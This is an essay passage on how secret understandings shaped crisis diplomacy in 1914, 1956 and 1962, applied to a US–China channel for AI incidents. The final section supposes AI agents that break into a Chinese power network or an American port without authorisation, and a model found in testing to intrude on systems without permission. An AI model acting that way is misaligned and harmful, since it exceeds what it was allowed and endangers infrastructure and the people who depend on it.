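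*The logic of secret alliances* (Bils and Smith, 2025) explains the same history with a formal model. In the model, a public alliance makes its members stronger, but it can also reveal that a state others had thought friendly is an adversary. When states are uncertain enough about who is on whose side, this second effect dominates and they form secret alliances. After the Second World War, the division into two blocs made alignments clearer, and nuclear weapons made alliances better deterrents, so states had less need for secrecy.

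Bils and Smith also find that secret alliances weaken the deterrent effect of public ones. The example of A and B suggests how this could happen. If nobody had secret partners, a public treaty would raise a rival's estimate of A's chances from 50% to 75%. But if rivals think that four in ten states without such a treaty have an equally useful secret partner, they already put A's chances at 60% without the treaty, so it adds only 15 percentage points.

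If Bils and Smith are right, secret pacts should become more attractive again as alignments become harder to read, for example among middle powers that deal with both Washington and Beijing. But if Kuo is right, secrecy would have to spread from one partner to the next, and there are few known secret pacts from which it could spread.

### What secrecy can achieve

Some concessions would fail if they became public. *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* (Yarhi-Milo 2013) explains why a rival might believe a private promise even though making it requires no sacrifice. When a leader who faces strong opposition at home secretly reassures an enemy, the enemy can hurt that leader politically by revealing the promise. The secret may also leak even if neither side wants it to.

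Suppose a leader gains 20 units from cooperation with an enemy but loses 50 if the secret promise behind it is exposed. A leader who intends to keep the promise faces perhaps a 10% risk of a leak and comes out 15 ahead on average. If the leader intends to break it, the cheated enemy might expose it 60% of the time, leaving the leader 10 behind on average. Only a sincere leader has a reason to make the promise. The figures are invented, but they show how the threat of exposure can make cheap talk credible.

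Yarhi-Milo examines Nixon's secret assurances to China in 1972 and the Israeli–Palestinian talks that led to the first Oslo Accord in 1993. Both cases produced results, so they show how private reassurance can work but not how often it does.

While preparing for Nixon's visit, Kissinger warned the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, that resistance was growing among American conservatives. He urged secrecy and hinted that Nixon would deliver far more on Taiwan than he could admit in public, according to a 2023 opinion column in the Taipei Times. Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, had just visited Taiwan and soon suspected that Nixon would give it away. Kissinger was thus telling Zhou where Nixon was vulnerable, which, on Yarhi-Milo's theory, gave Zhou a reason to believe the hints.

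Taiwan was not a party to these talks about its future, and the secrecy left problems for later governments. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says in *What is the Secret Agreement between the United States and China* that American officials privately promised Beijing for decades that they would honour an acknowledgement about Taiwan, while publicly pretending they had never made it. The group says worsening relations are now severely testing China's faith in those assurances, and warns that the original bad faith could end in a major war. That is a strong claim about a dispute with many causes, but a president will find it harder to keep a predecessor's promise that neither could defend in public.

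Nixon shared his secret with his rival, who could then threaten to expose it. Yarhi-Milo's argument depends on that threat, so it supports confidential talks on a crisis channel but not a promise that one party hides from the other. The threat would also be less effective if Washington made it against a Chinese leader, who faces less open opposition than an American president.

States can also be open about who receives information while keeping its contents secret. Governments often have intelligence about another state's violations but withhold it to protect their sources. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that a properly equipped international organisation can solve this problem by acting on the intelligence without publishing it. They compiled new data on intelligence disclosures and analysed all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the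 International Atomic Energy Agency became better able to protect intelligence, member states shared more and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell.

The agency's inspection powers also grew in the 1990s, so better secrecy may not explain the whole change. The arrangement gives the states that supply intelligence some quiet leverage. Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* extends the argument to commercially sensitive information, which governments and companies are similarly reluctant to disclose.

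Two governments with a crisis channel could each tell the other who else will see its messages. If A tells B from the start that certain allies will see B's notifications, B can write with those readers in mind and won't discover the arrangement later. B may leave out more detail, but it would do that anyway once it suspected the allies were reading.

### When disclosure provokes

Telling a rival about a new partner can provoke an attack if the partner is not yet ready. Suppose state A's partner needs a year before it can help, and A's rival B learns of the plan now. B can still fight at even odds, and fighting now is worth 40% of the stake to B. In a year A will demand at least 65%, leaving B no more than 35%, so B does better to attack now.

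Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, ask why new alliances rarely provoke wars of this kind. They argue that the prospective allies can offer the rival concessions to make up for its coming loss of power, but only if the alliance adds limited power or takes effect gradually. In the example, A could immediately give B something worth 5% of the stake.

What the rival already knows matters too. *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* reanalyses data from two groups of scholars who had disagreed about whether defensive alliances provoke conflict or deter it. It suggests that alliances provoke conflict only when the two sides have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter it when they have such a history. This fits Bils and Smith's model, since a treaty against an old enemy reveals little about whose side its members are on. Beijing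 would probably learn less from a new American commitment to Japan, a long-standing ally, than from one to a state it had thought neutral.

Publicity can also affect states outside the dispute. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that exposing violations of international rules can weaken those rules, by showing that cheating is common and by making the cheater look more threatening. In 2014 slides for an early version, they propose that a government should obscure what it knows only if exposure would not make the violator comply and would probably lead other states to commit violations of their own. Otherwise, it should publicise the violation. They set out to examine 13 nuclear weapons programmes that American intelligence had identified but the states concerned had not openly demonstrated.

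Rivals sometimes keep a secret together for similar reasons. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought Western aircraft. Here too, the rival knew, and both sides helped limit the war by hiding the Soviet role from outside audiences.

A secret is more likely to come out the longer it has to be kept. If the chance of exposure is 5% a year, the risk is about 0.2% over a two-week negotiation and 40% over ten years. Secrecy therefore suits a short negotiation over a concession better than a standing arrangement behind a crisis channel, where discovery could discredit years of messages.

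Provocation is likely to be the greater danger when the partner is not yet ready to help, or when its alignment would surprise the rival. Misjudgement is likely to matter more when the partner is ready and strong enough to change the outcome of a war, especially if the rival already considers it unfriendly. In that case, disclosure reveals little new about the partner's alignment and corrects a serious mistake about its strength.

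A strong partner that is not yet ready creates both dangers. In the example, hiding a partner worth 25 points leaves no peaceful bargain, and announcing it early gives B a reason to attack. A could instead limit the partner's promised help to no more than 20 points. A peaceful bargain would then exist even if B knew nothing about the partner, and B would gain nothing by attacking early if it found out.

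## Secret understandings in 1914, 1956 and 1962

In the spring of 1914 Britain began secret naval talks with Russia, and Germany found out. In 1956 Britain and France hid a war plan from the United States, their most important ally. Six years later Kennedy secretly promised Khrushchev to remove the American missiles from Turkey, without telling the Turks. None of these governments had a hotline yet, so the secret understandings affected what they said through ambassadors, letters and personal envoys.

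### Britain's talks with France and Russia

Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, but it did not promise to fight for either. In January 1906, during its dispute with Germany over Morocco, France asked whether it could count on British help. Sir Edward Grey, the new foreign secretary, would not promise any. But he let British and French officers plan together, because the French pointed out that without preparation Britain could not help in a sudden war, even if it wanted to. He consulted only the prime minister and two other ministers, as he told the House of Commons eight years later (Hansard, *HC Deb 03 August 1914 vol 65 cc1809-32*, 1914). The full Cabinet did not learn of the talks until 1911.

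Ministers then wanted the limits of these consultations in writing. On 22 November 1912, Grey wrote to the French ambassador that consultation between experts did not commit either government to act. He wrote that if either government had grave reason to expect an unprovoked attack, the two would immediately discuss whether to act together. He also wrote that the positions of the two fleets were not based on a commitment to cooperate in war.

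France had by then concentrated its fleet in the Mediterranean, which left its northern coast exposed. On 2 August 1914 Grey promised the French ambassador that the Royal Navy would protect the coast against a German attack. Britain had never agreed to do this in exchange for the French deployment, but Grey now felt that Britain could not stand aside. The next day he told the Commons that the coast was "absolutely undefended" and that the French had felt safe leaving it so because of their friendship with Britain.

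In the spring of 1914 the Russians asked for naval talks of their own. According to Mombauer (2016), in *Sir Edward Grey, Germany, and the Origins of the First World War*, Grey agreed because he feared that Russia might lose patience with Britain and make a deal with Germany. The Cabinet approved in May. The talks had barely begun when war broke out, and they produced no agreement.

### Grey's answer of 11 June

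Berlin knew about the naval talks almost from the start. Benno von Siebert, a secretary at the Russian embassy in London, had been copying the embassy's correspondence for the German government for years. In May German officials passed the story to the newspaper *Berliner Tageblatt* without revealing their source. They hoped British Liberals would protest and stop the talks.

On 11 June an MP asked Grey whether Britain had recently made a naval agreement with Russia or was negotiating one. Grey referred him to Prime Minister H. H. Asquith's statement of March 1913 that no unpublished agreement would restrict Britain's freedom to stay out of a European war. He said this was still true and that no negotiations had concluded that would make it less true. "No such negotiations are in progress," he added, and he thought none were likely.

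Grey could defend each word of his answer, because by "such negotiations" he meant talks that would limit Britain's freedom to act, and he did not think the naval talks would. But the MP had asked whether any talks were pending, and a listener would naturally have taken the answer as a no. Grey admitted in his memoirs that his reply, though true, had not answered the question.

Parliament learned more on 3 August, when Grey described the French talks and asked the House to consider what Britain owed France. Percy Molteno, a member of Grey's party, read out the June answer and complained that ministers had led their supporters into "false security", as Hansard's *HC Deb 03 August 1914 vol 65 cc1848-84* (1914) records. He had understood that Britain was free to choose and now heard that it had obligations of honour, though Grey insisted that the House could still decide for itself.

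The German government had read the Russian embassy's letters, so it took the June answer as evidence that Grey would mislead people about the Entente. A vaguer reply, or a refusal to discuss naval matters, would have done less harm. Grey could also have said that naval officers were talking and that nothing they discussed would bind the government. Berlin would have learned little from this, but many Liberals would have objected, and the Russians might have taken it as a snub.

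The Germans also could not ask Grey to explain himself, since quoting the letters would have exposed Siebert. On 9 July, after the Germans had spent weeks drawing their own conclusions, Grey partly corrected the record. He told the German ambassador, Prince Lichnowsky, that British officers had occasionally held conversations with their French and Russian counterparts, but that these had no aggressive purpose and left the governments free.

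### What Berlin misread

Siebert gave Berlin accurate copies of the Russian embassy's papers, but these showed mainly what Russian diplomats and their superiors wanted from the negotiation. Some Russian naval officers wanted a great deal, including British merchant ships to carry Russian troops across the Baltic to Pomerania, on Germany's northern coast. British ministers had agreed to nothing of the kind. *Détente 1914* (Otte, 2013) refers to German "(mis-) perceptions" based on intelligence from the embassy.

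The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, took the reports very seriously. Early in July he spoke of them to his secretary, Kurt Riezler, who wrote in his diary that the chancellor regarded the naval talks, and a landing in Pomerania, as the last link in a chain. The diary's July 1914 entries survive on loose sheets, and some historians suspect that Riezler rewrote them later. But Mombauer finds other signs of alarm in Berlin, and concludes that the news destroyed what little trust Bethmann had in Grey.

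The secrecy also hid a plan that might have reassured him. Grey's private secretary, Sir William Tyrrell, was to visit Germany secretly in the summer of 1914, but the visit never took place. Otte, who reconstructed the plan, sees it as a sign that relations were improving, and argues that Grey was less firmly tied to France and Russia than his critics believe. Only a few people in London and Berlin knew about the plan, so it could do little to offset the leaked Russian letters.

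Bethmann had speculated in March that Britain would probably stay neutral at the beginning of a continental war, and he still hoped for this in July, despite repeated warnings from Lichnowsky. This hope could fit with a belief that Britain was drifting towards Russia, if Britain had not yet committed itself. In that case Russia had a partner that was not yet ready to help, and Germany would be worse off in a few years than it was in 1914. Bethmann also said on 8 July that Germany might still break up the Entente if France or the Tsar backed away from war.

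### Trust in British mediation

On 26 July, three days after Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia, Grey proposed that Britain, France, Germany and Italy confer in London to find a settlement. A similar conference of ambassadors had succeeded during the Balkan wars of 1912–13, partly because London and Berlin each restrained a partner. A German official who had read the embassy's letters had reason to doubt that Britain would still restrain Russia. Germany rejected the conference.

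Grey's messages in the last week also gave Berlin an inaccurate picture of British policy. On 29 July the British Cabinet, in one minister's phrase, "decided not to decide" what Britain would do. Grey then warned Lichnowsky not to count on British neutrality, and told France and Russia that Britain was under no obligation to fight. The warning to Lichnowsky was more definite than British policy. According to Mombauer, the Germans took it at face value and did not realise that only Grey and Winston Churchill favoured intervention so far. The warning angered Kaiser Wilhelm II, who covered the ambassador's telegrams with insults and called Grey "a false dog", but it did not make him change course.

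Historians disagree about whether more trust would have changed anything. Mombauer thinks it would not have. In her view, Germany's leaders wanted British neutrality but were ready to go ahead without it, and Austria-Hungary cared even less what London thought. She argues that historians who study the crisis from London's perspective have exaggerated Grey's influence, whether they praise or blame him. Among the scholars she reviews who hold him more responsible, Christopher Clark calls his mediation "half-hearted", and Andreas Rose argues that years of loyalty to France and Russia had left him with fewer ways to mediate. *Postponing the Evil Day*, an essay on Grey's policy, replies that recent critics have shown more vigour than careful reasoning.

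The evidence that the leak damaged trust is much stronger than the evidence that it changed the outcome. Germany had promised to support Austria-Hungary on 5 and 6 July, three weeks before Grey proposed his conference, so distrust of the conference cannot explain that decision. The leak could have made Bethmann more willing to risk making that promise. But Riezler listed Russia's growing army and Austria's decline in the same diary entry, and nobody knows what Bethmann would have done if he had worried only about those.

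### The plan made at Sèvres

In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal, in which the British government and French investors held most of the shares. President Dwight Eisenhower told the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, several times that he opposed using force to get it back. From 22 to 24 October, British, French and Israeli representatives met secretly in a villa at Sèvres, outside Paris, to plan a war.

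*Sèvres Protocol (1956)*, an encyclopedia entry, lists each country's reasons: Britain feared losing control of the canal, France was angry at Egypt for helping rebels in Algeria, and Israel was worried about cross-border raids, the blockade of its southern port and Egypt's new Czechoslovak weapons. *The Protocol of Sèvres, 1956* (Shlaim, 1997) says the French brought Britain and Israel together, and describes the main aim as overthrowing Nasser.

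The three governments agreed on a timetable:

- On the evening of 29 October, Israel would launch a large attack towards the canal.
- On 30 October, Britain and France would call on both sides to stop fighting and move ten miles away from the canal. Egypt would also have to accept a temporary Anglo-French occupation of key positions.
- If Egypt did not agree within 12 hours, British and French forces would attack it early on 31 October.

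They also agreed to keep the arrangement strictly secret. David Ben-Gurion, the prime minister, signed for Israel, and Christian Pineau, the foreign minister, signed for France. Patrick Dean, a Foreign Office official, signed for Britain, according to King's Collections' *Copy text of the Protocol of Sevres, 24 Oct 1956* (1956). Eden had not wanted a written agreement. He sent Dean back to Paris the next day to ask for the other copies, but the French and Israelis kept theirs.

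### What Washington heard

The Americans could see that Israel was mobilising, and reconnaissance flights had found more French fighter aircraft there than France had admitted to supplying. But Israel had recently fought a serious border battle with Jordan, and American officials thought Jordan was the likely target. Over dinner on 28 October the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, who had been at Sèvres six days earlier, told the American ambassador that he too was worried about Jordan. According to the ambassador's later account, he asked Lloyd about an attack on Egypt, and Lloyd said his government had no information.

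Britain had no ambassador in Washington at this point. The old one had left in October, and his successor, who travelled by sea, did not arrive until 8 November. On the evening of the Israeli attack, Eisenhower called in the British diplomat running the embassy and told him that the United States would keep its promise, made in a 1950 declaration with Britain and France, to help the victim of an attack in the region. He expected Britain to do the same. The diplomat could not tell Eisenhower that Britain was on Israel's side, because nobody had told him about the plan.

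Eden's government thus kept its ordinary line to Washington open and staffed it with someone who could answer honestly without revealing anything. This protected the secret for a few more hours, but it also meant that the Americans could not rely on a British diplomat's assurances even if he believed them.

### How the ultimatum gave the plan away

Britain and France announced their demands on the afternoon of 30 October. Eisenhower wrote to Eden that he had learned of them from the press, as Eden's explanation was still on its way.

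The terms made collusion easy to suspect. Most Israeli troops were still well east of the canal, so a line ten miles from it allowed them to advance. Egypt, which had been attacked, would have to withdraw from its own territory and accept foreign troops. Britain and France said they were acting to separate the two armies, but their troops did not land until 5 November, when Israel already held almost all of Sinai and the fighting had nearly ended.

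American officials concluded that their allies had deceived them without seeing the protocol. The United States took the matter to the United Nations Security Council, where Britain and France used their vetoes. It then won a large majority in the General Assembly for a ceasefire. It also refused to support a British request for money from the International Monetary Fund while the fighting continued. Investors were selling sterling, and Britain accepted a ceasefire on 6 November without waiting for France's agreement, which Shlaim told The Irish Times left France "in the lurch" (*Revisiting the lessons of the Suez crisis nearly six decades on*).

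Washington would probably have opposed the invasion even if Eden had announced it in advance, since Eisenhower had said for months that he would. But an announcement might have shown Eden how far the Americans would go to stop the attack. He kept the plan secret and assumed that Eisenhower would complain and then accept the result.

### The Soviet threats

On 5 November the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to the British, French and Israeli governments. He asked Eden what position Britain would be in if a stronger country attacked it with modern weapons, and mentioned rockets. He also proposed to Eisenhower, as Brezhnev would to Nixon in 1973, that American and Soviet forces act together to stop the war. The White House called this unthinkable and warned against sending Soviet troops to the region.

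Moscow risked little by making the threats. Soviet missiles of the time could not have reached London from Soviet territory. The United States was already pressing Britain and France to stop and was about to end the war anyway, so the threats let the Soviet leaders share the credit for ending it. The quarrel also drew attention away from Hungary, where Soviet troops had moved to crush an uprising on 4 November.

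Khrushchev, who led the Soviet Communist Party, boasted that the fighting had stopped within a day of Bulganin's letters. British Cabinet records and financial figures suggest that American pressure was the main cause, although the letters also worried ministers. Some historians think Khrushchev made nuclear threats over Berlin from 1958 partly because he believed such threats had worked at Suez. If they are right, the split between the Western allies led him to take larger risks.

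Eden denied the plan until he left office. On 20 December 1956 he told the Commons that the government had not known in advance of the Israeli attack, and he resigned three weeks later. Participants began publishing parts of the story in the 1960s. Extracts from Ben-Gurion's diary appeared in 1986, and the text of the protocol became public about ten years later. The British and American governments repaired their relations within months, under a new British prime minister. Many French leaders concluded that France could not depend on either ally and should have its own nuclear weapons, which it was already working to develop.

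### The promise about the missiles in Turkey

In October 1962 the United States had 15 Jupiter missiles in Turkey. They carried nuclear warheads and could reach the western Soviet Union, but an attacker could easily destroy them because they stood in the open and took time to prepare for launch. In a public letter on 27 October, Khrushchev demanded their removal in exchange for removing the Soviet missiles from Cuba. In an earlier private letter, which took longer to arrive, he had asked only for a promise not to invade Cuba.

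Accepting the public demand would have solved the problem with Moscow but created one in NATO. The alliance had approved the missiles, Turkey wanted to keep them, and other members would have asked whether the United States would bargain away their defences too. That evening Kennedy and about eight advisers agreed that his brother Robert should give the Soviet ambassador a private assurance. They did not tell the rest of the president's crisis committee, including Vice President Lyndon Johnson.

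Dobrynin (1962), *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy*, records the Kennedy brothers' offer to withdraw the missiles from Turkey. When Dobrynin asked about Turkey, Robert Kennedy answered that if this was the only obstacle, the president saw no "insurmountable difficulties", as quoted by Awesome Stories. He said the greatest difficulty was discussing it in public. He thought the president would need four or five months to withdraw the missiles.

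Robert Kennedy's own memorandum of the meeting is more guarded. He wrote that he had ruled out any deal but had been sure that the matter could be resolved after some time. Barton Bernstein, one of the first historians to examine the declassified records, called the assurance a "hedged promise". An American official could describe it as a forecast and a Soviet official as a commitment.

The Soviet side tried to put the agreement on Turkey in writing. On 29 October Dobrynin delivered a letter from Khrushchev setting it out, but Robert Kennedy handed the letter back the next day. *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (1962) reports that Kennedy confirmed there was an "understanding" and that the missiles in Turkey would go, but without any mention of a connection with Cuba. He refused to exchange letters about it, explaining that such a letter might surface one day and ruin his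 political career.

By saying this, he also told the Soviet government how to hurt him, which made the assurance more believable, according to Yarhi-Milo's theory. Khrushchev could also see whether the Kennedys kept their word. The last Jupiters left Turkey in April 1963, about when Robert Kennedy had said they would.

### Did the secret end the crisis?

Kennedy offered Khrushchev something he had asked for, in a form that NATO did not have to accept in public. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw his missiles from Cuba. Later histories based on Soviet records indicate that he had already decided to accept the promise not to invade Cuba when Dobrynin's report of the offer arrived during a meeting of the leadership. He was also afraid that events were getting out of control after Soviet forces shot down an American aircraft over Cuba. Although the order of events suggests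 that the offer persuaded him, it may only have made easier a decision he would have taken anyway.

Kennedy seems to have been ready to go further than the secret offer. In 1987 his former secretary of state, Dean Rusk, revealed that Kennedy had prepared a way for the head of the United Nations to propose a public trade, which Kennedy could then accept, but he never used it. Bernstein judged that the documents he had seen were not enough to establish what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had refused to retreat. Without the secret offer, the crisis might have lasted longer and ended in an open trade, which would have been worse for NATO but would not necessarily have made war more likely.

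### What the secret cost

The missiles Turkey lost had little military value, and American submarines with more modern missiles took over their task. But the Turkish government had publicly objected to being used in a trade with Moscow, and American officials told it that there had been no trade. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara, who was in the room when Kennedy approved the offer, told Congress the same in 1963. Once the Turks learned the truth, they would have less reason to trust later American assurances.

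The promise was kept secret from Cuba too. Fidel Castro was already furious that Khrushchev had not consulted him. He said much later that he first learned of the promise in 1963, when Khrushchev read him some of the Soviet leader's correspondence with Kennedy during a visit to the Soviet Union. Because the promise was secret, Khrushchev could not cite it to answer critics at home and in China who said he had given in. His colleagues held the Cuban adventure against him when they removed him in 1964.

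In Washington the secret damaged Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, who had been partly right when he suggested during the crisis that the United States might have to give up the Jupiters. In December 1962 a magazine article written with help from Kennedy's circle quoted an unnamed official saying Stevenson had "wanted a Munich", meaning a surrender like the one to Hitler in 1938.

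Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days*, the best-known account of the crisis, left out the bargain. Kennedy had described it in his notes for the book, which was published in 1969 after his death, but his editor, Theodore Sorensen, deleted the references and admitted this only in 1989. Sorensen said the notes had been "very explicit" that the Jupiters were part of the deal, according to a history by Philip Nash quoted in Awesome Stories. Until then, as the National Security Archive recounts, Rusk and President Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had maintained that Robert Kennedy gave only an informal assurance, though many scholars suspected he had gone further.

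Readers therefore learned that Kennedy had won by blockading Cuba and threatening an attack. In the traditional version, described by History News Network, he accepted Khrushchev's first letter, ignored the second and got the missiles removed without giving anything in return. Bundy admitted in 1988 that hiding the assurance had misled colleagues, successors and allies into thinking that firmness had been enough.

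The effect of this mistake on later decisions is harder to show. Some historians connect it with Vietnam, where Johnson tried to make North Vietnam back down by steadily increasing the bombing. There is no good evidence that he knew about the Jupiter promise when he became president in 1963. But Rusk, McNamara and Bundy did know, and they all supported the bombing in 1965. The false lesson could have encouraged Johnson and won him public support, but it cannot explain their advice.

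Kennedy answered the better of Khrushchev's two letters in public and dealt with the inconvenient one in private. Crisis planners who studied the published record would also have drawn the wrong conclusion about communication, that they should ignore an inconvenient message and answer a better one.

### Comparing the three

| Case | Who did not know | When they found out | Whether a settlement depended on it |
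|---|---|---|---|
| Naval talks with Russia, 1914 | Germany, an adversary; most of the British Parliament | Berlin knew before the crisis, from a spy | No |
| Sèvres Protocol, 1956 | The United States, an ally; Egypt, the target | Washington suspected it within a day or two; proof came decades later | No; the secret served a plan for war |
| Jupiter assurance, 1962 | Turkey and other allies; Cuba | Not during the crisis; Sorensen admitted it in 1989 | Partly; it made a settlement easier, but Khrushchev may have been ready to accept without it |

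For a crisis channel, the most important difference between 1914 and 1962 is who the secret was kept from. Khrushchev knew about the assurance, so it changed how he understood Kennedy's public messages, as Kennedy intended. Bethmann knew about the naval talks only from stolen letters, and Grey did not know that Bethmann had them. Each interpreted the other's messages without knowing what the other knew.

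In 1914 the German government knew enough to distrust Grey but not enough to judge what he had promised, and this partial knowledge was particularly damaging. It would have had less reason to doubt him that summer if it had known nothing. 
Full knowledge would have shown it how little the naval talks had achieved, and perhaps that Grey's secretary was planning a visit to Germany. Full disclosure would not have helped Eden in the same way in 1956, because he was hiding something worse than the Americans had feared.

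Keeping a secret from an ally can be as risky as keeping it from an adversary. In 1956 the ally was the United States, which had the power to stop the operation and used it. In 1962 Turkey could not have stopped the removal of American missiles, but its objections could have made the offer much harder to carry out. Kennedy also needed the secret to hold for only a few months, until the missiles were gone, while Eden needed the Americans to keep believing a story that his own ultimatum contradicted.

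These three cases are famous, and the comparison leaves out secrets that were never revealed. The success of 1962 also depended partly on luck. If the Turkish government had learned of the assurance on 28 October, Kennedy would have had to either admit it to NATO or deny it publicly. A denial could have made Khrushchev doubt that the promise still held while he was removing his missiles from Cuba.

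## Third parties around the US–China AI channel

No undisclosed understanding is publicly documented to have disturbed a channel for AI incidents. The US–China channel has hardly had time to produce a case, since neither government has announced that it is working. The lack of documented cases also proves little, because American officials hid the bargain over the missiles in Turkey for more than 25 years. Both governments' relations with other states and with companies could change what they say on the channel. Parts of those relations are public, but any effect on the channel is still conjecture.

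### Relations that could change a message

The United States shares intercepted communications with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The arrangement, often called the Five Eyes, grew out of a 1946 British–American agreement that the two governments published only in 2010. The current terms are secret, but under one well-known rule, the agency that supplies intelligence decides who else may see it. If Australian intelligence officers noticed an American AI agent inside a Chinese network and told Washington, American officials would normally need Australia's consent to use that information in a warning to Beijing. No government has said publicly how it would handle such a case.

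Allies also hear about what Washington and Beijing tell each other. Trump telephoned Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, after each of his three meetings with Xi in 2026. After the September call, she said he had explained the talks "in quite some detail", but she declined to say more, according to Fakti.bg's *Takaichi discusses Trumps meeting with Xi, Tokyo monitors rapprochement*. A Chinese official drafting a warning to Washington should assume that Tokyo may hear of it, though nobody outside the two governments knows whether Trump would pass on such a message.

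Trump has reportedly carried complaints in the other direction, raising Japan's objections to Chinese export restrictions with Xi in September. Xi replied that China's dispute with Japan should stay separate, according to Tiền Phong's *Tổng thống Mỹ Trump thúc Trung*, which cites the South China Morning Post. The story relies on unnamed sources, and neither government's published account of the visit mentions Japan directly.

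Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests American companies' models before release. The British government has published memoranda of understanding with companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, but the institute publishes only some of its test results, and the public does not know when it would share the others with another government. If the institute found that a model tended to break into systems without permission, and the same model later broke into a Chinese bank, the US government might tell China that the intrusion was unexpected. That message would look false if the British findings then leaked, even if no American official had read them.

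China and Russia have said little about military AI. Their diplomats discussed it in Beijing in early 2024, and Russia's foreign ministry said afterwards that they had compared doctrine and would work closely together in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. The two countries also notify each other of ballistic missile launches under a 2009 agreement, but they have published no equivalent for AI incidents. There is no public evidence that Beijing has promised to share American warnings with Moscow. Washington would have good reason to worry about such a promise, because a warning that described a flaw in a power company's software would reach a government whose military hackers, according to American prosecutors, have cut off electricity in Ukraine.

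The meeting of Trump, Xi and Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November did not publicly connect Russia to the AI incident channel. Their joint declaration, which Sputnik reproduced from the White House in *Trump, Putin, Xi Discussed International Situation, Strategic Stability* (2026), has four points, on United Nations reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear risks. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reported that the leaders had also pledged closer cooperation on AI, but the declaration contains no such pledge. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that the three governments' published versions differ mainly in the order of names, so differences between them do not explain the discrepancy.

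Xi proposed a crisis communication mechanism for the United States, China and Russia, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. He also wanted the three countries to communicate before acting on major sensitive issues, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. The peace declaration includes neither idea. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said officials from the three countries would keep coordinating. He gave no public indication that this would include AI incidents. If it did, Russia could learn about the US–China AI channel, to which it does not belong.

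Countries that host data centres matter because an AI agent can run outside its developer's country. The American chip restrictions of November 2026 were meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. Shipments of such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States, CNA reported. All five countries depend on Washington for chips and trade heavily with China. Any of them might ask Washington or Beijing to promise to consult it before naming it as the place an intrusion came from, though no such promise is public.

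The American companies SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the White House accord of September 2026, which ties them to their own government. According to CNA, each agreed at a meeting on 3 December to aim for an independent committee of its board to review its compliance by the end of January. None of the milestones limits what Washington may tell Beijing. The White House also repeated its assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat", in a statement that did not describe the discoveries. Chinese officials could reasonably wonder what the companies had told Washington. This matters for the channel because the digital signatures that would prove a message genuine depend on cryptography.

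### A data centre in a third country

In this invented case, an American company's agent runs in a data centre in a third country, the host. Washington has privately promised to consult the host's government before naming the host in connection with any incident. The host asked for this because it does not want China to treat it as a party to an attack. In return, it promised to have the data centre's operator disconnect any agent that its developer could not stop.

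| Hour | What happens | What Beijing knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters the control network of a Chinese power company | Nothing |
| 4 | The American company notices and calls the US duty office | Nothing |
| 5 | American officials ask the host for permission to name it; the host wants to question the operator first | Nothing |
| 8 | Washington stops waiting and sends an alert without the location | An American company's agent is in the network and still active |
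| 10 | Chinese investigators trace the traffic to the data centre | The location, from its own evidence |
| 12 | Beijing asks where the agent is running; the American officer says he cannot discuss it | Washington is holding something back |
| 16 | The host agrees, and Washington sends the location | A fact it has had for six hours |

Although everyone in this example acts in good faith, the promise delays the alert by about three hours and keeps out a fact that Beijing then finds for itself. The answer at hour 12 is honest, but it sounds like a refusal to help stop the agent. Beijing could suspect that Washington hid the location to keep the agent running, or that American intelligence officers use the data centre. Chinese officials already tend to look for hidden motives. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the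 U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that they see any American initiative involving restrictions "as being a trap".

The method used earlier for denials illustrates the effect. Suppose the alert has lowered Beijing's suspicion of a deliberate attack from 50% to 40%. Suppose also that Beijing thinks 80% of attackers would leave out the location but only 20% of innocent governments would, because it knows of no innocent reason to do so. When Beijing discovers the omission, its suspicion rises to 73%, so Washington would have been better off sending only a telephone number.

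If Beijing decided to disable the data centre, it would damage the host country, whose government had asked Washington to promise consultation in order to stay out of trouble. Washington could explain this promise at hour 12, but Beijing could not check it, and the explanation would reveal a private arrangement in the middle of a crisis.

The example depends on Beijing finding the location before the host agrees. If the agent routed its traffic through several countries, it might hide its location for days, giving Washington time to supply it before anyone noticed the omission. The power company's own records would show the data centre's address if the agent connected directly, so omitting it would conceal very little.

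### The same incident with China as the sender

Suppose a Chinese company's agent runs in the same data centre and enters the network of an American port. Beijing has made the host the same promise. This time the location is more sensitive because it would show Washington where a Chinese company is using powerful computers abroad. If those computers contain restricted American chips, the company might lose access to them and the host might have trouble getting more. Beijing would then have its own reason to leave out the location, and Washington could wrongly conclude that Beijing was protecting an attack rather than the company's chips.

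American officials would also have a recent reason for distrust. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by collecting their output. The agencies said Beijing was probably aware of this, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. China called the accusation groundless. Officials who believe Beijing tolerated the copying would be slower to accept that it knew nothing of the intrusion.

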